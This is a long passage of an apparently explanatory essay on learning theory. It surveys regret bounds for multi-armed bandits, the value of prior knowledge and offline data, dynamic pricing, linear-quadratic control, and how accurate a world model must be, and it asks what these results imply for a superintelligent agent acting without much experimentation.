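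This rule's total regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ, or about 160 for a gap of 0.1, however many rounds it plays. Some regret is unavoidable because the agent has to find out which arm is which. Over a long enough run, every algorithm has a regret of at least about 1/(4Δ), or 2.5 for the same gap, in one of the two possible worlds. This holds even if the agent sees both arms' rewards in every round.

Partial knowledge doesn't always prevent regret from growing. Suppose arm 1 always pays zero, and the agent knows that arm 2 is either better or worse by exactly 0.1. If arm 2 is worse, picking arm 1 will never rule out the confusing world in which arm 2 is better, and Bubeck and colleagues prove that regret must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. They also claimed that an agent that knows only the best arm's mean must still incur regret of order ln T / Δ for some gap Δ. Lattimore and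 Munos (2014) contradict this in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* with an algorithm that does better on the same kind of problem.

Lattimore and Munos also show that the agent need not know any of the means if every world in which the best arm's mean is close to its true value has the same best arm. Suppose the agent knows only that the two means add up to 0.9. If arm 1's rewards average 0.5, the agent can infer that arm 2's mean is about 0.4, so it learns as much about both arms whichever it picks.

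In this case, an agent that never explores and always picks the arm that currently looks better will, on average, pick the wrong one about 200 times, mostly early on, and have a total regret of about 20. Its regret is still about 20 after a billion rounds, for which the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound was about 414.

In simulations by Lattimore and Munos, their algorithm, which uses known structure of this sort, usually had lower regret than a standard one that ignores it. Their algorithm did slightly worse when the structure was no help.

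### Paying for confidence

All of these results assume that the agent's knowledge is true. Under Bubeck and colleagues' rule, an agent that assumes a gap of 0.01 when the gap is 0.1 still finds the better arm, but the order of its regret rises about a hundredfold. An agent that assumes a gap of 0.4 may do much worse. It would accept any average above 0.3, so after an unlucky start with arm 1 it might settle on arm 2 and lose 0.1 per round forever.

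The Graves–Lai bound applies even to an agent that is almost certain a confusing world isn't real, as long as its algorithm is consistent and its model class contains that world. Jun and Zhang describe an imaginary oracle that is told the true world and still tries inferior arms, because it has to maintain its regret guarantee in the other worlds. A confident agent would presumably drop the guarantee and pick the arm it believes is best. The bound would then no longer apply, but the agent would lose more if it were wrong.

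Lattimore and Munos calculate how much more an agent must lose in one possible world if it limits its loss in another. In one of their examples, a company repeatedly decides whether to buy a new kind of advertising. It already knows its returns without the advertising, so it learns only when it buys. Suppose the advertising either raises or lowers the average return per decision by 0.1, and the company makes a million decisions. If it limits its expected loss to 5 in the world where the advertising is bad, its expected loss in the world where the advertising is good must be at least about 6,760. If it never buys the advertising, it loses 100,000 in the good world.

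Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, gives a more general result for unrelated arms. An agent might want especially low regret if one favoured arm turns out to be the best, as a company might with its existing strategy. For ten arms and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, the best it can do is roughly this:

| Worst-case regret if the favoured arm is best | Worst-case regret if the least favoured arm is best |
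|---|---|
| 3,000 | at least 3,000 |
| 300 | at least 30,000 |
| 30 | at least 300,000 |
| 9 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the agent is almost completely protected in the world it expects but could lose everything in another. The same trade-off appears when an agent hopes that its many actions work through a few observable intermediate causes. *Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that the agent can exploit this structure only by accepting higher regret if the structure is absent. With 10,000 actions, 100 intermediate outcomes and a million rounds, an agent that fully exploited the structure would have no useful guarantee if the structure were absent.

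Acting on confident beliefs can still be the better choice under these results. Suppose the agent could choose between the first two rows of the table, and the figures were its actual losses. The second row would be better on average as long as the favoured arm had more than about a 91% chance of being the best. The agent therefore gains from betting on what it believes only if its confidence is well founded. The frontier also assumes that the arms are unrelated and that the unexpected worlds are possible. An agent with good grounds for excluding those worlds loses nothing by ignoring them.

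The regret from a mistaken prior also depends on whether the agent can see the rewards of actions it didn't take. Lattimore contrasts bandits with the experts setting, where the agent sees the reward of every action in each round. In the experts setting, an agent that gives the best action a prior weight of ρ can keep its regret over T rounds to order √(T · ln(1/ρ)). Over a million rounds, cutting that weight from one in ten to one in a million raises this only from about 1,500 to about 3,700. Even a badly mistaken prior therefore adds fairly little regret if the agent gets evidence about actions without having to take them. An AI that could watch many other people and companies try different things would be partly in this position, but it would still face the bandit problem for a plan that nobody had tried.

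### A price, not a ceiling

The second part of the reply doesn't require the agent to know much at the start. A regret lower bound doesn't limit how good the best available action is, or stop the agent from eventually choosing it every time.

An agent that initially knows nothing about two arms can try each one 5,000 times and then stick with the one that did better. This exploration adds 500 to its regret, and the chance that it settles on the wrong arm is about one in 3.5 million. For the other 990,000 rounds, it almost certainly performs as well as an agent that knew the better arm from the start. The regret lower bound therefore describes the reward lost while learning and does not limit how well the agent can perform afterward.

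Low regret and good final performance can conflict. An agent that keeps its losses down tries inferior arms as little as it can, so it has less evidence about which arm is best. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (2021) finds that when an adversary may set the rewards, no algorithm can be optimal at both minimizing regret and identifying the best arm. A developer who cared only about the finished system might accept a lot of regret during training, especially in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm.

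The regret from learning can still be too large, as it was for the earlier agent that faced more unrelated situations than it had rounds. The distinction also doesn't hold for decisions that an agent makes only once. A clinic with one patient and two untested treatments can't average the loss from a mistake over later patients. Many important decisions are partly like this, such as whether to release an organism into the wild. The agent needs to know enough beforehand, from related cases or from theory, because learning afterwards can't make up for a fatal error. Cohen and Hutter's theorem describes the same problem for a long-lived agent.

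An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they call this reasonable. In the LessWrong thread, Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, suggests exploring only where the agent is unsure of the result but confident that no lasting harm will follow. He does this when he tries a dish that he may not like but is confident won't kill him. This approach requires the agent's model to be right about which mistakes the agent can recover from, though it can be wrong about many other things.

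## How much regret prior knowledge removes

An agent that knows which action is best has no regret, while the full worst-case bound applies to one that knows nothing. A superintelligence would be somewhere in between. Several results quantify regret for partly informed agents, some measuring knowledge in bits and others in records of past actions.

### The price of a bit

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, published what they believed were the first regret bounds that depend on how unsure the agent is about which action is best. They measure this uncertainty by its entropy. If A* is the best action, then in bits

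H(A*) = Σₐ P(A* = a) · log₂(1 / P(A* = a))

An agent that thinks each of 1,024 arms is equally likely to be the best has 10 bits of uncertainty. If it narrows the choice to two equally likely arms, it has 1 bit left. Only uncertainty about which arm is best counts, so the agent may still have no idea how bad the other arms are.

The bound applies to Thompson sampling, and its proof compares what the agent expects to lose in a round with what it expects to learn:

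Γₜ = (expected regret in round t)² / (expected bits gained in round t about A*)

This is the information ratio, which *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes as roughly the "cost-per-bit" of information about the best action. When the ratio is small, the agent has high regret only in rounds where it learns a lot about the best action.

The rest of the proof is short. Write Iₜ for the bits the agent expects to gain in round t. Its expected regret in that round is √(Γₜ · Iₜ), so if the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, total regret is at most √Γ · Σₜ √Iₜ. For a given total of information, the sum of the square roots is largest when every round provides an equal share, so it is at most √(T · Σₜ Iₜ). Finally, the agent cannot expect to learn more about A* than it was unsure of at the start, so the information adds up to at most H(A*). Therefore

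BR(T) ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T)

For rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most about 0.35K, where K is the number of arms, even if the agent considers some arms more likely than others to be the best. To see why the bound grows with K, suppose the arms are unrelated and equally likely to be the best, so Thompson sampling is equally likely to pick any of them. Suppose also that learning that an arm is the best would raise its expected reward by x, whichever arm it is. The agent's expected regret in the round is then x, because knowing the best arm would let it earn x more on average. Its pick has a 1/K chance of being the best arm, so it expects to gain at least on the order of x²/K of information. Dividing the squared regret, x², by this gives a ratio of at most order K.

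The ratio is much smaller if the arms are related. If the reward is a linear function of d known features of each action, Γ is at most about 0.35d, however many actions there are. If the agent sees every action's reward in each round, Γ is at most about 0.35. For 1,024 arms and a million rounds, the upper bounds on regret are:

| How the agent learns about the arms | 10 bits of uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.1 bit |
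|---|---|---|---|
| Each reward reveals only that arm's quality | 59,600 | 18,800 | 6,000 |
| Rewards are linear in ten known features | 5,900 | 1,900 | 590 |
| It sees every arm's reward in each round | 1,900 | 590 | 190 |

Russo and Van Roy distinguish hard knowledge, which defines the model class, from soft knowledge, which makes some environments in that class more probable than others. In the table, learning that ten features determine the rewards lowers the bound about as much as cutting uncertainty about which arm is best from 10 bits to 0.1. If an agent has one favourite among 1,024 arms, 0.1 bit of uncertainty means it is about 99.5% sure that the favourite is best.

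Hard knowledge matters even more when there are many possible plans. Suppose an agent funds five of twenty independent projects, and its reward is their average return. If it treats the 15,504 possible portfolios as unrelated arms, the ratio is at most about 5,400. If it sees how each funded project did, the ratio is at most about 0.28, and the regret bound is about 140 times lower for the same entropy.

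A larger example is a plan made up of 300 yes-or-no choices, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different plans. If each combination of choices has an effect unrelated to the others', a million rounds are useless for finding the best plan. If the effects of the choices simply add up, an agent with no idea which plan is best loses an average of at most about 0.18 per round over a million rounds, and an agent with 10 bits of uncertainty about the best plan loses at most about 0.03. Real plans presumably fall between these extremes, since a drug's effect can depend on the patient's other drugs, but rarely on everything else about the patient.

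Entropy can also overstate how much an agent needs to learn. A seller who can set prices to a hundredth of a cent may be unsure which of a million prices is best, even though thousands of them earn almost the same amount. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the method to problems with many actions and recovers a near-optimal bound for the linear case. When time is short, *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* proposes a version of Thompson sampling that looks for a good enough action instead of the best one.

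### What the agent still has to lose

These upper bounds limit Thompson sampling's regret, but they don't show that every agent must have that much regret. In 2014, Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that took the prior into account. Shufaro and colleagues provided such bounds ten years later.

Shufaro and colleagues start from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If K actions are equally likely to be the best, and an agent has gathered I bits about which one it is, it will name the wrong one with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂K. With 1,024 actions and 4 bits, it is wrong at least half the time. They combine this probability with the reward that a wrong choice loses.

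One of their bounds concerns an agent that gathers at most R bits, where R is no more than log₂K. Under the least favourable prior, its regret is at least of order √(KT · log₂K / R). With K = 1,024 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, and leaving out constants, this is about 32,000 if the agent gathers 10 bits and about 101,000 if it gathers 1 bit. An agent that gathers no bits has regret proportional to T.

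The other bound concerns what the agent doesn't know at the start. It is of order

√(KT · H(A*) / log₂K)

For the same arms and rounds, again without constants, this gives:

| Uncertainty about the best arm | Order of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 32,000 |
| 1 bit | 10,100 |
| 0.1 bit | 3,200 |

So an agent that starts with nine of the ten bits it needs avoids only about two-thirds of the regret. This bound and Russo and Van Roy's both scale with √H(A*). Apart from constants, they differ by a factor of √(log₂K), which is about 3.2 here.

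These figures are worst cases over priors with the stated entropy. Shufaro and colleagues state the result for any given prior, provided the agent gathers at least a minimum amount of information, but it can't hold for all priors. For example, suppose the agent knows that one of two arms is the best and thinks them equally likely. It has 1 bit of uncertainty, but it can ignore the other 1,022 arms. Russo and Van Roy's bound for two arms then limits its regret to about 830, however many other arms there are.

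The harder kind of prior has one strong favourite and a small chance that one of the other arms is better. Suppose the agent is 93.5% sure that arm 1 is the best and divides the remaining 6.5% equally among the other 1,023 arms. Its uncertainty is again about 1 bit. If one of those arms is better than arm 1, it is better by 0.125, and all the rest are worse than arm 1 by 0.125. Finding the better arm would take on the order of 1,024/0.125², or 66,000 tries, which would add about 8,000 to the agent's regret. If the agent always plays arm 1 instead, it loses nothing in most cases and 125,000 in the others, which also averages about 8,000, so neither choice makes its expected regret small even though it is nearly sure which arm is best.

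### Almost certain

The square root stops applying when q, the probability that the agent's favourite arm is not the best, is very small. An agent that always picks its favourite loses at most one unit of reward per round, and only if another arm is better, so its Bayesian regret is at most qT. In the example with one favourite, searching the other arms gives regret on the order of √(q · KT) for the worst-case gaps between arms. Never searching is therefore better once q falls below about K/T, which is roughly one in a thousand for 1,024 arms and a million rounds.

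Below that threshold, regret falls in proportion to the chance of error. An agent with one chance in 100,000 of being wrong loses at most 10 on average over a million rounds without exploring. The threshold falls as T grows, because a mistake adds more regret over more rounds. Over a billion rounds, the chance of error would have to be below about one in a million before exploring stopped being worthwhile in the worst case.

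This partly supports both sides. A good prior, such as 93.5% confidence in the right action, can leave a large part of the worst-case regret in place, while an almost certain prior removes nearly all of it. These averages assume that the agent's probabilities are right. Nobody has estimated H(A*) for decisions such as how to develop a drug or run a company, so we can't yet use the formulas to tell which case would apply to a superintelligence.

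Agents can also get information from an outside source instead of by trial. Shufaro and colleagues tested this with language models answering sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. A small model processed each question, and the system could pass it to a larger model for a penalty of 0.1 points. One version of the system used the small model's probabilities for the four answers to decide which questions to pass on, and the other chose them at random.

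The small model was Gemma 2B and the large one was Mixtral 8x7B. When half the questions were passed to the large model, regret was about 38 if the first method chose them and 44.5 if they were chosen at random. Regret was 67 with the small model alone and 22 with the large one alone. For one pair of models of similar size, the first method had almost no advantage over random choice. The experiment shows that an agent can make better use of a limited number of questions if it has some idea of what it doesn't know, but it doesn't test the size of the theoretical bounds.

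### Learning from somebody else's sales

In practice, much of an agent's knowledge would come from records of what other people did. For ordinary bandits, these records can replace exploration. According to *Online Pricing with Offline Data* (Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2019), Shivaswamy and Joachims showed in 2012 that when the arms clearly differ in quality, an upper bound on regret falls from order log T to a constant once the records contain on the order of log T tries of every arm. In the two-armed example with a gap of 0.1, a few thousand recorded tries of each arm would be about enough.

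Past records rarely cover every option so evenly. Bu and colleagues study a seller who has n past sales observations, possibly all at the same price, and must set a price in each of T new rounds. Average demand at price p is α + βp, where β is negative and the seller knows neither α nor β. Average revenue is p(α + βp), which is highest at p* = −α/(2β). A price that differs from p* by x loses |β|x² per round on average, so small errors reduce revenue only slightly.

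Suppose all the past sales were at one price, a distance δ from the best one. The lowest regret a seller can achieve is then of order

min{√T, max(T/(nδ²), ln T/δ²)}

up to logarithmic factors. The formula comes from the fact that two points determine a line. The records provide one point, and the seller gets the other by charging a price near what it thinks is best. After t rounds, it has n sales observations at the old price and about t near the new one. The squared error in its estimate of the slope is therefore of order 1/(min(n, t) · δ²), and it loses about that much in the next round.

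As long as t is below n, the loss per round shrinks as 1/t, and the total loss is at most about ln T/δ². After that, the old records provide the less accurate of the two points, so more sales at the new price no longer reduce the error much, and the remaining rounds add a loss of about T/(nδ²). If that added loss exceeds √T, the seller does better by experimenting with prices as if it had no records.

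Over a million rounds, a seller with no sales records has regret of about 1,000. Records of sales at a single price, 0.5 from the best one, don't lower this until there are about 4,000 of them. Regret falls to about 400 with 10,000 records and about 100 with 40,000. It reaches a floor of about 55 at roughly 72,000 records. More records at the same price don't lower it further, because the seller still has to make sales at another price to find the slope of demand. As with the earlier figures, constant factors could change all of these considerably.

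Bu and colleagues' other main finding, which they call counter-intuitive, is that records help least when the past price was close to the best one. Halving the distance between the two prices from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the threshold from 4,000 sales to 16,000, and the floor from 55 to about 220. If the past price was within about 0.03 of the best, no number of records at that price brings regret below the order of √T. Sales at two nearby prices give a poor estimate of the demand line's slope, so the seller has to move away from the old price to learn it. That also moves the seller away from the best price and loses revenue.

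Varied prices avoid this problem. If the past prices had a standard deviation of σ, regret is usually of order

min{√T, T/(nσ² + min(n, T) · δ²)}

where δ is now the distance from the average past price to the best one. The term nσ² keeps growing with the number of records, so there is no floor. The table compares three sets of records for a million new rounds, ignoring constants. In the last column, the standard deviation is 0.5.

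| Past sales observed | One price, 0.5 from the best | One price, 0.03 from the best | Varied prices, averaging 0.03 from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 55 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 10,000,000 | 55 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

A seller with enough varied records doesn't need to explore. It can fit a line to the old sales once, charge the resulting price in every round and get roughly the figures in the last column. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that old observations may already contain the answer, but it works here only because someone varied the prices in the past.

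The middle column depends on what the seller has to guarantee. Bu and colleagues consider only pricing policies that keep regret to about √T, up to a logarithmic factor, on every demand line the seller thinks possible. A seller whose old price was already optimal could keep it and lose nothing, but would do badly if demand were different. If the old price were off by 0.01, keeping it for a million rounds would lose only about 100. So a seller with good independent reasons to trust the old price can beat the bound by giving up the guarantee, just as an agent can give up its guarantee in a world it thinks very unlikely.

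The guarantee also includes a rare exception. If the records are numerous and varied, and their average is extremely close to the best price, the seller can test for this and charge the average. Regret is then of order Tδ², so in this case a smaller distance δ reduces regret.

Bu and colleagues also simulated three made-up markets, 500 times each. Their algorithm keeps a set of demand lines that fit all the sales so far, old and new, and charges the price that would earn the most if the most profitable of these lines were true. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, it lost 4.61% of the best possible revenue with no past sales records and 1.06% with records of 1,000 sales at a single price. They also adapted an older algorithm to use the same records. With one setting, the older algorithm had higher regret with the records than without them in two of the three markets, so useful data may not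 lower regret if the algorithm uses them badly.

The pricing model is simple, with one product, a straight demand line and customers who never change. But unlike in the earlier example, where all 1,000 recorded workers pick arm 1, records of sales at a single price can greatly reduce the regret from trying another. This requires that the agent knows the form of the demand curve and that the old price was some way from the best. If the old price was nearly the best, the records help less, but there is also less to gain by changing it.

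### Which part is missing

The seller with unlimited sales data at one price knows one point on the demand line exactly. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, had already compared this seller with one who knows nothing about demand. They found that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds is of order √T for the seller who knows nothing and, according to Bu and colleagues, log T for the seller who knows one point. Ignoring constant factors, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 for the first seller and about 14 for the second. Over a billion rounds, it is about 31,600 for the first and 21 for the second.

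Knowing one point on the demand line still leaves infinitely many possible lines and, usually, infinitely many possible best prices. The point helps so much because all the remaining lines cross there and differ everywhere else, so the seller can learn which line is true from sales at almost any price it might want to charge. Keskin and Zeevi's result requires the known price to be at least some fixed distance from the best one, and their algorithm needs a lower bound on that distance. Bu and colleagues point out that no firm knows its average demand at a price exactly, since that would take infinitely many sales.

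Linear control gives a similar result for a system that changes over time. An agent controls a system whose next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A · xₜ + B · uₜ + noise

Here x is the state and u is the agent's action. In a heated room, x might be the difference from the desired temperature and u the change in heating. A describes how quickly the difference fades by itself, and B describes how much the heating changes it. The agent's loss grows with the squares of x and u. If the agent knows neither A nor B, the best known algorithms have regret of order √T.

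*Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (Cassel, Cohen and Koren, 2020) shows that an agent that knows B can reduce regret to order (log T)². Random disturbances keep moving the state, so the agent sees how the system responds to them whatever actions it takes. The paper's algorithm therefore never explores deliberately. It starts with a safe controller it is given, then works in phases, each four times as long as the last. At the start of each phase, it estimates A from all the data so far and switches to the controller that would be best if the estimate were correct. If the state grows dangerously large, it returns to the safe controller permanently.

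The errors in the agent's estimates shrink roughly as 1/√t, and the regret in each round depends on the square of the error. Regret per round therefore falls roughly as 1/t, as it did for the seller with one known point, so total regret grows only logarithmically.

If the agent knows A but not B, it can also achieve regret of order (log T)², but only if the best policy uses all the controls in response to changes in the state, so that no combination of them stays nearly idle. The agent then learns the effect of its controls by using them as it would anyway. With a million rounds, (log T)² is about 190 and √T is 1,000, but the omitted constants depend on the size of the system and the costs involved, so the advantage may appear only over very long runs.

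When the condition fails, Cassel and colleagues prove that regret of order √T is unavoidable in the worst case. In the heated room, this could happen if the best policy were to leave the heating almost untouched. The agent would then learn almost nothing about B by acting well, just as the seller learned little about the slope by charging a price close to the old one. Their proof uses a system with one state variable and one control, so only two numbers describe how it responds. The agent already knows one of them, but its regret can still grow at the same √T rate as if it knew neither.

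## How close to correct a world model must be

The sellers and controllers in the last examples knew some facts exactly and others not at all. A superintelligence would more likely have a world model that is roughly right about many things. How much it could lose by trusting that model depends on what "roughly right" means, and researchers use several standards that can differ greatly.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, rank several standards from strict to loose. Under the strictest, every policy must produce almost the same distribution of histories in the model as in reality. A looser standard requires only that each policy's expected reward be about the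 same in the model as in reality. The loosest requires only that the best achievable reward be the same in both.

Their example is an environment with a television playing static. A model that leaves out the static fails the strictest standard, but it may still predict every policy's reward perfectly. The loosest standard is of little use for planning. A model that swaps the means of two arms, 0.5 and 0.4, still gives the correct value for the highest mean, but an agent that relies on the model picks the wrong arm every time.

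### Errors that compound

Many results measure a model's error one step at a time, using total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the truth, and its expected reward is within ρ. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and a task lasts L steps. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the model can misjudge the total reward of any policy. In the fixed-length form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, and with ε as total variation, the limit is

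error in predicted total reward ≤ ρL + εL(L − 1)/2

The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the length of the task, but the effect of transition errors can grow with its square. One wrong transition can put the agent in a state the model did not predict, which may change every later reward. If each step has at most an ε chance of a wrong transition, the chance that one has happened by step t is up to about εt, and adding up those chances over L steps gives about εL²/2.

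For long tasks, the formula can exceed the total reward available. Lobel and Parr therefore derive the exact worst case, which for a model with correct rewards is L − (1 − (1 − ε)^L)/ε. They show that it can occur with only two states. In reality, the agent stays in a state that pays 1 at every step. In the model, it has a chance of ε at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing and that it can never leave. As a share of the largest possible reward, the worst error is:

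| Steps in the task | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045% | 0.45% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that picks the best policy according to the model can lose up to twice this much, because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the one the agent picks. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the loss could be nearly 10% of the largest possible reward. Most real losses should be smaller, since the worst case requires errors that are all in the same direction and that the agent can't undo. For example, a driver whose model of the steering is slightly off corrects the car's course a moment later.

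The same ε describes a much better model when it measures error over whole histories rather than single steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version of the lemma for each case. If the model's distribution over complete 100-step histories is within 0.001 of the truth, its error in predicting total reward is at most 0.1, compared with 4.8 if only each single step is that accurate. So a claim that a model is "99.9% accurate" means little unless we know whether the figure applies to single steps or whole histories.

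How accurate the model needs to be also depends on how close the competing plans' scores are. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that simulates several candidate plans and scores each result between 0 and 1. If a plan has L steps and the model's error per step is ε, the error in the plan's predicted score is at most Lε plus any error in the scoring. The agent is certain to pick the best candidate if that candidate's true score beats the second best by more than twice this bound. With 100 steps, ε = 0.0001 and perfect scoring, an advantage of more than 0.02 is enough. A model that predicts the score directly doesn't build up error with each simulated step, but it has to learn from scored plans, which may not exist for a new kind of problem.

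### The plan that nobody has tried

The simulation lemma assumes that the model is accurate for every state and action. Developers usually train a model to have a low average error on past data, which is a much weaker condition. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) includes only errors in situations that the policy visits, so even large errors elsewhere don't affect the bound. But a new policy may visit situations that are rare in the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with a separate term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

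Coverage is the extent to which past data include the situations and actions that a new plan would use. Dann and colleagues measure it with a constant, κ, such that the plan uses each combination of situation and action at most κ times as often as it appears in the data. The model's average error along the plan is then at most κ times its average error on the data. Suppose a plan relies entirely on an action that makes up one in a thousand of the recorded actions. Then κ is 1,000, and the model could have an average error of 0.001 on the data while being completely wrong about that action. If the action never appears in the data, as when all 1,000 recorded workers pick arm 1, no value of κ is large enough and the bound no longer applies.

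A planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and a prediction may be high because the model is wrong. Suppose a familiar plan yields a reward of 0.7, and the model predicts this correctly. Another 1,000 untried plans each yield 0.5, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average size of these errors is only about 0.08, but the highest estimate will be about 0.82. The agent will almost certainly choose an untried plan and lose 0.2. With a million untried plans, it would expect a higher reward but still lose 0.2.

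So greater planning ability doesn't make up for an inaccurate model, and may make the problem worse by letting the agent compare more plans. A common remedy is to penalize plans that go far beyond the data. This prevents many such mistakes but also makes the agent reject new plans that would have worked.

Dann and colleagues propose finding the errors instead. They train a second policy whose reward is the model's prediction error, so that it seeks out the situations the model gets most wrong, and then collect data there. In experiments on control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the improved simulator came close to the best real performance. But the second policy has to act in the real environment to find these errors, so the method reduces the agent's later regret only by doing some of the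 exploration that a good model was supposed to make unnecessary.

A model can be correct even when coverage is poor. The constant κ doesn't account for what data about one action imply about another. For example, a seller who knows that demand is linear can learn a lot about demand at one price from sales at another, and engineers can calculate loads for bridges that nobody has built. The records don't directly test an untried plan, so confidence in it depends on whether the general law also holds for that plan. A separate danger is that the model underrates an action, because the agent may then never take it and discover the mistake.

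### A slightly wrong prior

An agent may instead start with a prior and correct its beliefs as it acts. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) calculate how much reward an agent can lose because of an error in its prior. Their main example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent in each round draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that environment.

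Suppose the prior is within total variation ε of the true distribution of environments, and the mean rewards of the best and worst arms differ by at most B. Over L rounds, the agent's expected reward is then at most

2L²εB

below what Thompson sampling would earn with the true prior. With 100 rounds and B = 1, an ε of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 20 out of a possible 100. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, which is more than the agent could lose by any means, so the guarantee is empty. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 out of 100, ε would have to be 0.00005 or less.

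The square of L appears for much the same reason as in the simulation lemma. On average, the error in the prior changes the agent's beliefs in each round by at most 2ε, so it changes the agent's choice with probability at most 2ε. Over L rounds, the two agents' histories differ with probability at most 2Lε, and when they do, their rewards can differ by as much as BL.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that this bound is within a constant factor of the best possible in the worst case. When there are far more arms than rounds and ε is much smaller than 1/L, they construct priors for which the loss is about L²ε/2. For 100 rounds and ε = 0.001, this is about 5, so the worst-case loss is roughly between 5 and 20. The upper bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, so it is the same for two treatments as for a billion possible designs.

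Bolder algorithms depend more on the prior. If the agent draws k environments in each round and takes the action with the highest reward in any of them, the upper and lower bounds become k times as large. Some Bayesian algorithms have no such guarantee. For example, an algorithm that always picks a particular arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being the best can behave completely differently after a tiny change in the prior.

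In the long run, a Bayesian agent should approach the best policy if its prior gives the true environment any weight. An error in the prior may therefore do the most damage on tasks of intermediate length, which are long enough for one early mistake to affect many rewards but too short for the agent to gather the evidence it needs to correct the prior. For example, a website choosing articles for a new reader may have only a few attempts before the reader leaves.

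### Nearly the right features

An agent can also have nearly correct knowledge if it knows that a weighted sum of certain features gives the reward of every action to within ε, but doesn't know the weights. In 2020, Simon Du and colleagues published a construction showing that this knowledge can save surprisingly little exploration. Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz worked out the construction's consequences for bandits the same year.

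The construction works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. With 11,000 features, a million actions can have feature lists of which any two match by at most 0.1, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If the weights equal that action's features, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other. A linear model is therefore accurate to within 0.1 for all million actions. But the agent doesn't know which action's features to use as weights, and trying a wrong action reveals only that its reward is 0. It needs about 500,000 tries on average, the same as it would with no features.

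Du and colleagues apply the idea to long tasks. A task with 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible sequences of choices, and the agent may have to try a large share of them to find the one that leads to the reward. The number of tries can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, L, even though the number of features needed for a good approximation grows only in proportion to L.

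Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz also proved that an agent can, after trying relatively few actions, find one that falls short of the best by only about ε√d, where d is the number of features and ε is the approximation error. This bound is about 0.03 with ten features and an error of 0.01. With 11,000 features and an error of 0.1, it is about 10, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Approximate features therefore help a great deal when there are few of them and the approximation is good.

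If the agent knew each action's reward, and not just the features, to within 0.1, it could pick the action with the highest predicted reward and lose at most 0.2 without exploring. Knowing the approximate form of the answer can be much less useful than knowing the approximate answer. An AI that knew which genes influenced a disease, but not how strongly, would know only the form.

### When small errors hardly matter

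In smooth control problems, a small error in the model can cause almost no extra loss. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) studies linear control, as in the earlier heated room. The agent estimates A and B, which describe how the system behaves, and then acts as if its estimates were exact. Once the error ε in these estimates is small enough, the extra loss per step is at most proportional to ε².

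A small error in the model adds little loss for the same reason that a slightly wrong price costs the seller little. Near the best choice, the loss is almost flat, so a small change in the agent's actions barely increases it. Suppose a room's temperature doesn't drift back by itself, and the agent gives equal weight to errors in temperature and to the use of heating. If it underestimates the effect of the heating by 10%, its average loss is only about 0.15% above the minimum. If it underestimates the effect by 20%, the excess is about 0.63%, roughly four times as much.

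Errors in the agent's estimates usually shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. The extra loss scales with the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/N. A hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 10 and the extra loss by a factor of 100.

 

The condition that the error be small enough matters. Suppose disturbances double at every step without control, and the agent believes its controls are twice as strong as they are. It then corrects too weakly, disturbances grow by about 12% a step, and the loss grows without limit. Mania and colleagues compare their method with a cautious controller designed to work for a range of possible systems. That controller's guarantee covers larger errors, but its extra loss falls only in proportion to ε. The cautious controller is therefore safer when the model is moderately accurate, but trusting the model is better once it is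 very accurate.

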